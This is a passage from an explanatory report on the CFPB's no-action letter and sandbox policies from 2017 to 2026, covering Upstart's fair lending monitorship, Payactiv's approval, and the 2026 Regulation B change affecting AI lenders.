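On December 1, 2020, the day after the second letter, the three parties appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. The firm examined whether the model produced unequal results and whether another model could reduce the inequality. It drew no legal conclusions, although the Bureau later described the monitor's job as determining whether the model complied with ECOA.

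Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how the monitor tested loan approvals for disparities. The monitor divided a protected group's approval rate by the rate for a comparison group, such as non-Hispanic white applicants. If the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance, the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative. It did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness at this stage, because even a legitimate measure of credit risk might be replaceable with one that has less unequal effects.

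The approval-rate ratio for Black applicants was below the 0.90 threshold in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The 2021 samples included only people who would have qualified with at least one lender if the model had approved them, so the lenders' own criteria could not explain the gap. The monitor also found lower approval rates for women and, in the 2022 report, for Hispanic applicants, but those ratios stayed above the threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher APRs, but the differences were too small to trigger a search for alternatives.

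Relman Colfax cautioned that these gaps did not by themselves prove a violation, and said it often found similar gaps in other credit models. It found no quantitative evidence that individual variables were close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not rule out that the model had combined several harmless-looking variables into a proxy.

All three quarters fell within the term of the second letter, when the Bureau had promised not to bring a discrimination case over the model.

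### The search for a better model

To look for alternatives, the monitor retrained Upstart's model many times, using different subsets of its variables and adjusting the settings that govern how the model learns. It measured each version's performance and the gaps between groups. An acceptable alternative could not create significant new disparities for another group or perform meaningfully worse than the existing model.

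The search produced a model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparities for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its own model by then, so the monitor did not recommend adopting an alternative to the old version. It recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on its current and future models.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and improved testing before every update. Upstart and the monitor disagreed over how much accuracy, if any, the company had to give up for a fairer model. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor estimated the range within which the existing model was likely to perform. If an alternative's estimated performance fell within that range, the monitor presumed it would serve Upstart's business about as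 well. Upstart instead wanted to measure the difference in accuracy between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference.

The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, with a likely range of 78 to 82, and a fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would consider the fairer model viable because its score falls within that range. But if both models are tested on the same loans, much of the luck affects them equally. A direct comparison might then show that the fairer model is reliably 0.3 to 0.7 points worse, and Upstart could reject it.

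Upstart argued that its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible, because the lenders and investors who supplied the money were highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that a difference could be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Some lenders accept larger losses of accuracy in their own fair lending reviews. The monitor also found that an alternative model could predict defaults almost as well as the existing one, even though it did worse when early repayment was included.

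Upstart's method more directly tests which model is more accurate. But developers build the existing model to maximize the chosen measure of accuracy, so an alternative will usually score at least slightly lower. If any reliably detected loss is enough to reject an alternative, a lender can search conscientiously for fairer models and almost never adopt one. The monitor's method avoids this problem, but it makes the acceptable loss depend on how uncertain the existing model's performance is, which may have little to do with the loss's practical consequences.

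The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, and neither courts nor regulators had set a specific threshold. The parties could not agree, and Relman Colfax published its final report on March 27, 2024. (A footnote in the Bureau's 2025 policy misdates it to 2023.) The parties and the monitor jointly recommended that regulators clarify when a lender must adopt a less discriminatory model. Upstart had described much the same gap in the rules in its 2020 application for a second letter.

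### Payactiv

Payactiv lets workers draw wages that they have earned but not yet received, a service known as earned wage access. On December 30, 2020, the Bureau granted it an approval under TILA for this service. The main legal question was whether the money was a loan, which could make it subject to TILA's rules on disclosing the cost of credit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Bureau reasoned that Payactiv's product was not "credit" under the act because the company did not assess workers' credit risk or require fees.

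The approval was valuable to Payactiv because wage advances were already controversial. American Banker's *Synchrony, PayActiv join CFPB's compliance sandbox* noted complaints about providers that charged large or hidden fees, and reported that Payactiv's protection would last two years. The Bureau did not grant any other wage-advance company an approval.

In 2022 the Bureau found evidence suggesting that Payactiv was using the approval in its marketing to imply that the Bureau endorsed the product. On June 3 it told the company that it was considering terminating the approval for this reason. Payactiv then asked for termination, and the Bureau issued the termination order on June 30, about six months before the two-year approval was due to expire.

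Because Payactiv made the request, the dispute over its marketing never reached a contested decision. Payactiv also had more to advertise than Upstart did. The Bureau had concluded that aspects of Payactiv's program complied with TILA, so the company could truthfully say that it had an approval, as long as it did not present this as a recommendation of the product. Others also described the grant enthusiastically. American Banker called it the Bureau's "blessing", and the law firm McGuireWoods titled its article *CFPB Grants Historic Approval To Payactiv* (2021). Even if Payactiv had worded an advertisement carefully, customers who saw the word "approval" could easily have mistaken a finding about one law for an endorsement.

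## The 2022 withdrawal and the rules for fintech and AI lenders since

On May 24, 2022, the Bureau replaced its Office of Innovation with an Office of Competition and Innovation. It said it had reviewed the no-action letters and the sandbox and found them "ineffective". It added that some participating firms had publicly claimed benefits the Bureau had expressly not given them. Upstart and Payactiv still held their grants that day, and both gave them up in June.

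The office also stopped reporting directly to the director and became part of the Bureau's research, markets and regulation division, according to American Banker's *CFPB scraps fintech sandbox program with changes to innovation office*. American Banker also reported that the office would stop processing applications for no-action letters. That report was premature. Consumer Finance Monitor later wrote that a Bureau spokesperson had said the policies were still in force and the Bureau was still accepting applications.

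The policies ended four months later. The Bureau needed authorization under the Paperwork Reduction Act to collect information through its application forms, and the authorization for the letters and the sandbox was due to expire on September 30. The Bureau announced in its *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022), published on September 27, that it would not seek renewal and was rescinding both policies. It kept the trial disclosure policy and continued to accept applications under it.

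The Bureau said it would notify firms with pending applications if it intended to do anything further, but it did not promise them a decision. The notice did not mention the letters and approvals it had already granted. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a spokesperson told Law360 that active ones remained valid.

### How well the Bureau supported its finding

In the September notice, the Bureau concluded that the policies did not advance innovation that benefits consumers. It gave no data and did not explain how it reached this conclusion. In May it had mentioned a review without describing the review's methods. When the Bureau referred to the 2022 review in January 2025, it cited only the September notice. None of these documents shows how many people used the products, whether firms would have offered them anyway, or what the Bureau would have counted as success.

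The Bureau also found that the policies fell short on transparency and stakeholder participation. This finding needed less evidence, because under the 2019 policies the public usually learned of a grant only after the Bureau had made it. But the Bureau could have fixed this problem by publishing applications and inviting comments, without ending the programs.

In January 2025 the Bureau gave fuller reasons. It said that Upstart had become a market leader after its 2017 letter even though other companies had similar models, and that outside observers appeared to have taken the letter as an endorsement. It made a similar complaint about how Payactiv advertised its approval. It also complained of "bait-and-switch" tactics, in which firms negotiated a letter and then materially changed the product.

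The Bureau based these reasons on two of the six recipients that held a letter or an approval, and did not discuss HUD, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase or Synchrony. Its account of Upstart also has errors. The 2017 letter was a nonbinding staff recommendation, but the Bureau wrote that it had committed itself in that letter not to enforce ECOA against the company. The Bureau first made a binding promise in the second letter, in November 2020, which the 2025 account describes as an extension of the first.

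The "bait-and-switch" charge is also weak, because the Bureau acknowledged in the same document that Upstart had followed the procedure and applied for a modification. Payactiv's case is better evidence that firms could make a grant look like an endorsement.

The complaint about a first-mover advantage is hard to reconcile with the finding that the programs were ineffective. Upstart grew after 2017, but that does not prove the letter caused the growth. If the letter did help Upstart win over banks and investors, it did part of what the Bureau intended, since the Bureau had argued in 2019 that legal uncertainty kept investors and partners away. The objection would then be that the benefit went to one firm or did not reach consumers.

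*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) studied the United Kingdom's sandbox, where the Financial Conduct Authority admits firms in groups. It compared firms that had entered with firms that had not, and earlier entrants with later ones. Entrants raised about 15 percent more capital after joining, and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any. These results do not show that consumers benefited, and the regulator chose which firms to admit. The Bureau would have struggled to repeat the study with ten grants, several of them to large banks or trade groups, but it could have compared prices, defaults or complaints before and after individual grants.

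Industry critics mostly objected to the instability. Eric Mogilnicki, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, told American Banker that each new leadership tore down its predecessor's work, causing "whiplash" for companies. In *CFPB ending no-action-letter, sandbox policies* (2022), the community bankers' association ICBA defended the policies as encouraging innovation under consistent oversight but, like the Bureau, offered no measurements.

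### What replaced individual relief

Chopra's alternative was to make markets easier to enter. The new office would study obstacles such as the dominance of a few companies in payment networks and credit reporting, and host events where entrepreneurs could describe their difficulties to regulators. The Bureau also planned a rule giving consumers access to their own financial data, which would make it easier for them to switch providers and would help start-ups that lacked the data large banks held.

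The Bureau encouraged companies with legal questions to petition for changes to its rules. It argued that this was fairer because any resulting action would apply to every company in the market. A rule could have settled the questions about disparities and accuracy that Upstart and its monitor left open. But a petition is only a request for a rule, and a lender with a model ready to launch could not expect a quick answer.

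The Bureau did give AI lenders general guidance on adverse action notices. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender could not excuse a failure to give specific, accurate reasons by calling its technology "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that May. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Bureau said that using the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms was enough only if the reasons selected were specific and were the principal ones. If a model rejected someone mainly because of their occupation, for example, the lender could not tick "insufficient income" just because that was the nearest item on the form.

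The circulars applied to all lenders. The Bureau told lenders that the reasons had to be accurate but did not say what to do when different methods of explaining a model gave different reasons.

### The January 2025 policies

On January 10, 2025, ten days before President Trump returned to office, the Bureau published new policies on no-action letters and sandbox approvals. It had let the old policies end in 2022 along with their paperwork authorization. It determined that the new letter policy did not need new authorization, which suggests that paperwork had not been a serious obstacle.

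The Bureau set the new conditions in response to its complaints about Upstart and Payactiv. It would not issue a letter on a topic to a single firm, and would invite the applicant's competitors to apply too. It would post each application online for 60 days of public comment. Recipients could not advertise their letters. A letter would last two years, but would lapse automatically if the company materially changed its product without first obtaining a modification. The Bureau attached the same conditions to sandbox approvals.

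Some of these conditions made an application risky or impractical. The Bureau could not give the original applicant a letter unless a competitor also wanted one, so rivals could block an application by not seeking letters themselves. The applicant also had to explain how consumers would benefit if it could sell the product "without compliance with the law at issue". In 2019 an applicant could say that it was uncertain how the law applied, but the new explanation came close to admitting a violation in a document that the Bureau would publish. The letter would not stop a state or a borrower from suing.

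Applicants also had to show that their product met an unmet consumer need, and greater access to the product was not enough by itself. An AI lender might have argued that people rejected by traditional lenders had such a need, but it could not have relied only on a higher approval rate.

The automatic lapse would have been especially inconvenient for lenders that regularly update their models. Upstart had earlier released about three major versions every two years. At that pace, if each version was a material change, it would have needed three modifications in two years to keep one letter in force. The Bureau kept its 30-day target for deciding on modifications, but it had been unable to review Upstart's changes quickly in 2022.

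The Bureau also barred companies that had faced a federal consumer finance enforcement action in the previous five years or were under a pending enforcement investigation. It generally would not consider applications from former Bureau attorneys acting as outside counsel. *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025), written by industry lawyers for Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, singled out the restrictions on past violators and former Bureau attorneys as significant. A new gap in the protection also allowed the Bureau to pursue a recipient for past conduct if it terminated a letter that it had itself granted unlawfully.

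Both policies lasted until May 12, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The Bureau's list of grants includes no letters or approvals from the four months they were in effect, and the required comment period alone would have taken about half that time.

### The 2025 withdrawals

Acting Director Russell Vought withdrew the two policies, along with 65 other guidance documents, in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The Bureau said it would issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It also said it had less need for guidance because it was cutting back its own enforcement.

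The Bureau gave no separate reason for ending the letters and the sandbox. Its general reasons do not fit them very well, since no company had to apply and a grant could reduce a company's legal risk. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" and said it would continue reviewing the documents. The list of withdrawn documents did not include the trial disclosure policy.

The Bureau also withdrew both adverse action circulars, but lenders must still give specific, principal reasons for adverse action because Regulation B itself requires them. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explained to consumer lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The law firm Venable warned companies in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts might already have adopted some of the Bureau's positions.

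Liput (2026) wrote in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the Bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on May 5, 2026, which suggests that it revived its guidance. Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, however, so the number and date may be mistakes.

### Regulation B after July 2026

The Bureau's largest change for AI lenders was its April 2026 rule removing the effects test from Regulation B. The rule carried out an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

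The rule went further than any no-action letter. Upstart's second letter had protected one company, temporarily and on conditions, whereas every lender has been free of disparate-impact enforcement by the Bureau under ECOA since July 21, 2026. Lenders do not have to apply for this protection or do any testing to keep it, and it has no end date. The Bureau took the position that ECOA does not prohibit disparate impact, so it did not answer Upstart's earlier question about how large a disparity was acceptable.

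The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and it restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use characteristics such as race to decide who qualifies for these programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

On May 27 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued to overturn the rule. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for discrimination, so the rule threatens their business and the legal basis for much of their work. The plaintiffs argue that the statute allows disparate-impact claims and that the Bureau adopted the rule improperly. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Written arguments are due through January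 12, 2027, and an appeal is likely whichever side wins.

Under the Bureau's rule, a rejected applicant can still make the same argument about the statute in a private lawsuit. The lender could reply that ECOA's safe harbor covers acts done in good faith in conformity with a Bureau rule. The applicant could answer that the Bureau had only removed a prohibition from Regulation B and had never approved the lender's model. A court would have to decide whether using the model counts as conforming to the new rule.

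### New proposals for AI tests

The Bureau's July 2026 regulatory agenda contains no new letter or sandbox program, judging by the summary in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). The agenda includes a proposed rule on how the Bureau issues guidance, which could affect any future program.

In an executive order of May 19, 2026, President Trump gave financial regulators, including the Bureau, 90 days to identify rules, guidance and no-action letters that unduly impede partnerships between fintech firms and regulated institutions. They then had until mid-November to "take steps to encourage innovation", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Executive Order Signals Major Shift in Federal Policy for Fintechs* (2026). A regulator could follow that instruction without creating a sandbox.

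The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act (H.R. 4801), a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have financial regulators set up "AI Innovation Labs" where companies could test AI projects. A company would identify in its application the rules or statutes it wanted waived or modified and propose another way of complying, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill in May 2026 and sent an amended version to the full House on June 24.

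The labs would offer something close to the exemptions that the Bureau dropped from its sandbox in 2019 after critics questioned its authority to grant them. Congress could provide that authority, but the bill's stated purpose is to let companies experiment "without expectation of enforcement actions", which does not necessarily protect them from private lawsuits.

### What an AI lender can ask for, and who can still sue

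As of December 2026, a nonbank lender that scores applicants partly by the college they attended has fewer options at the Bureau than it had in 2020. It can still apply for a trial disclosure waiver to test a new adverse action notice. It can also petition for a rule or ask for an addition to the official commentary on Regulation B, though either would benefit its competitors equally. ECOA's safe harbor still allows the Bureau to approve a practice, but the Bureau no longer has a policy that lets lenders apply for approval.

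The Bureau's future leadership and staffing are also uncertain. The Senate Banking Committee has advanced a new nominee for director, according to Law360's *Republicans Move Trump's CFPB Pick Ahead To Full Senate*. A court has paused part of a lawsuit over staff cuts until 60 days after the nominee, Brian Johnson, is confirmed or until January 3, 2027, whichever comes first, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026).

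The lender is now unlikely to face a disparate-impact case under ECOA from the Bureau or the FTC, since both have stopped enforcing such claims. Both agencies can still act if the lender intentionally discriminates or gives rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Applicants can sue over the same conduct, and they can still argue in court that ECOA covers disparate impact. If the lender makes mortgages, applicants can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

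States can apply their own discrimination and consumer protection laws, which the Bureau's rule does not change. They can also enforce federal consumer finance law under Dodd-Frank, but the Bureau now reads that power more narrowly. In May 2025 it rescinded a 2022 interpretation that put almost no limits on state enforcement, and argued that some restrictions on its own enforcement also apply to states, according to RegReport's *CFPB rescinds interpretive rule on states' enforcement of CFPA* (2025).

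State regulators are paying closer attention to AI. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide to help state examiners assess the use and risks of AI, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Our Newsletter Is Moving to LinkedIn* (2026). Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) cites media reports that Governor Gavin Newsom planned to appoint Chopra to lead a new California consumer agency that includes the state's financial regulator.
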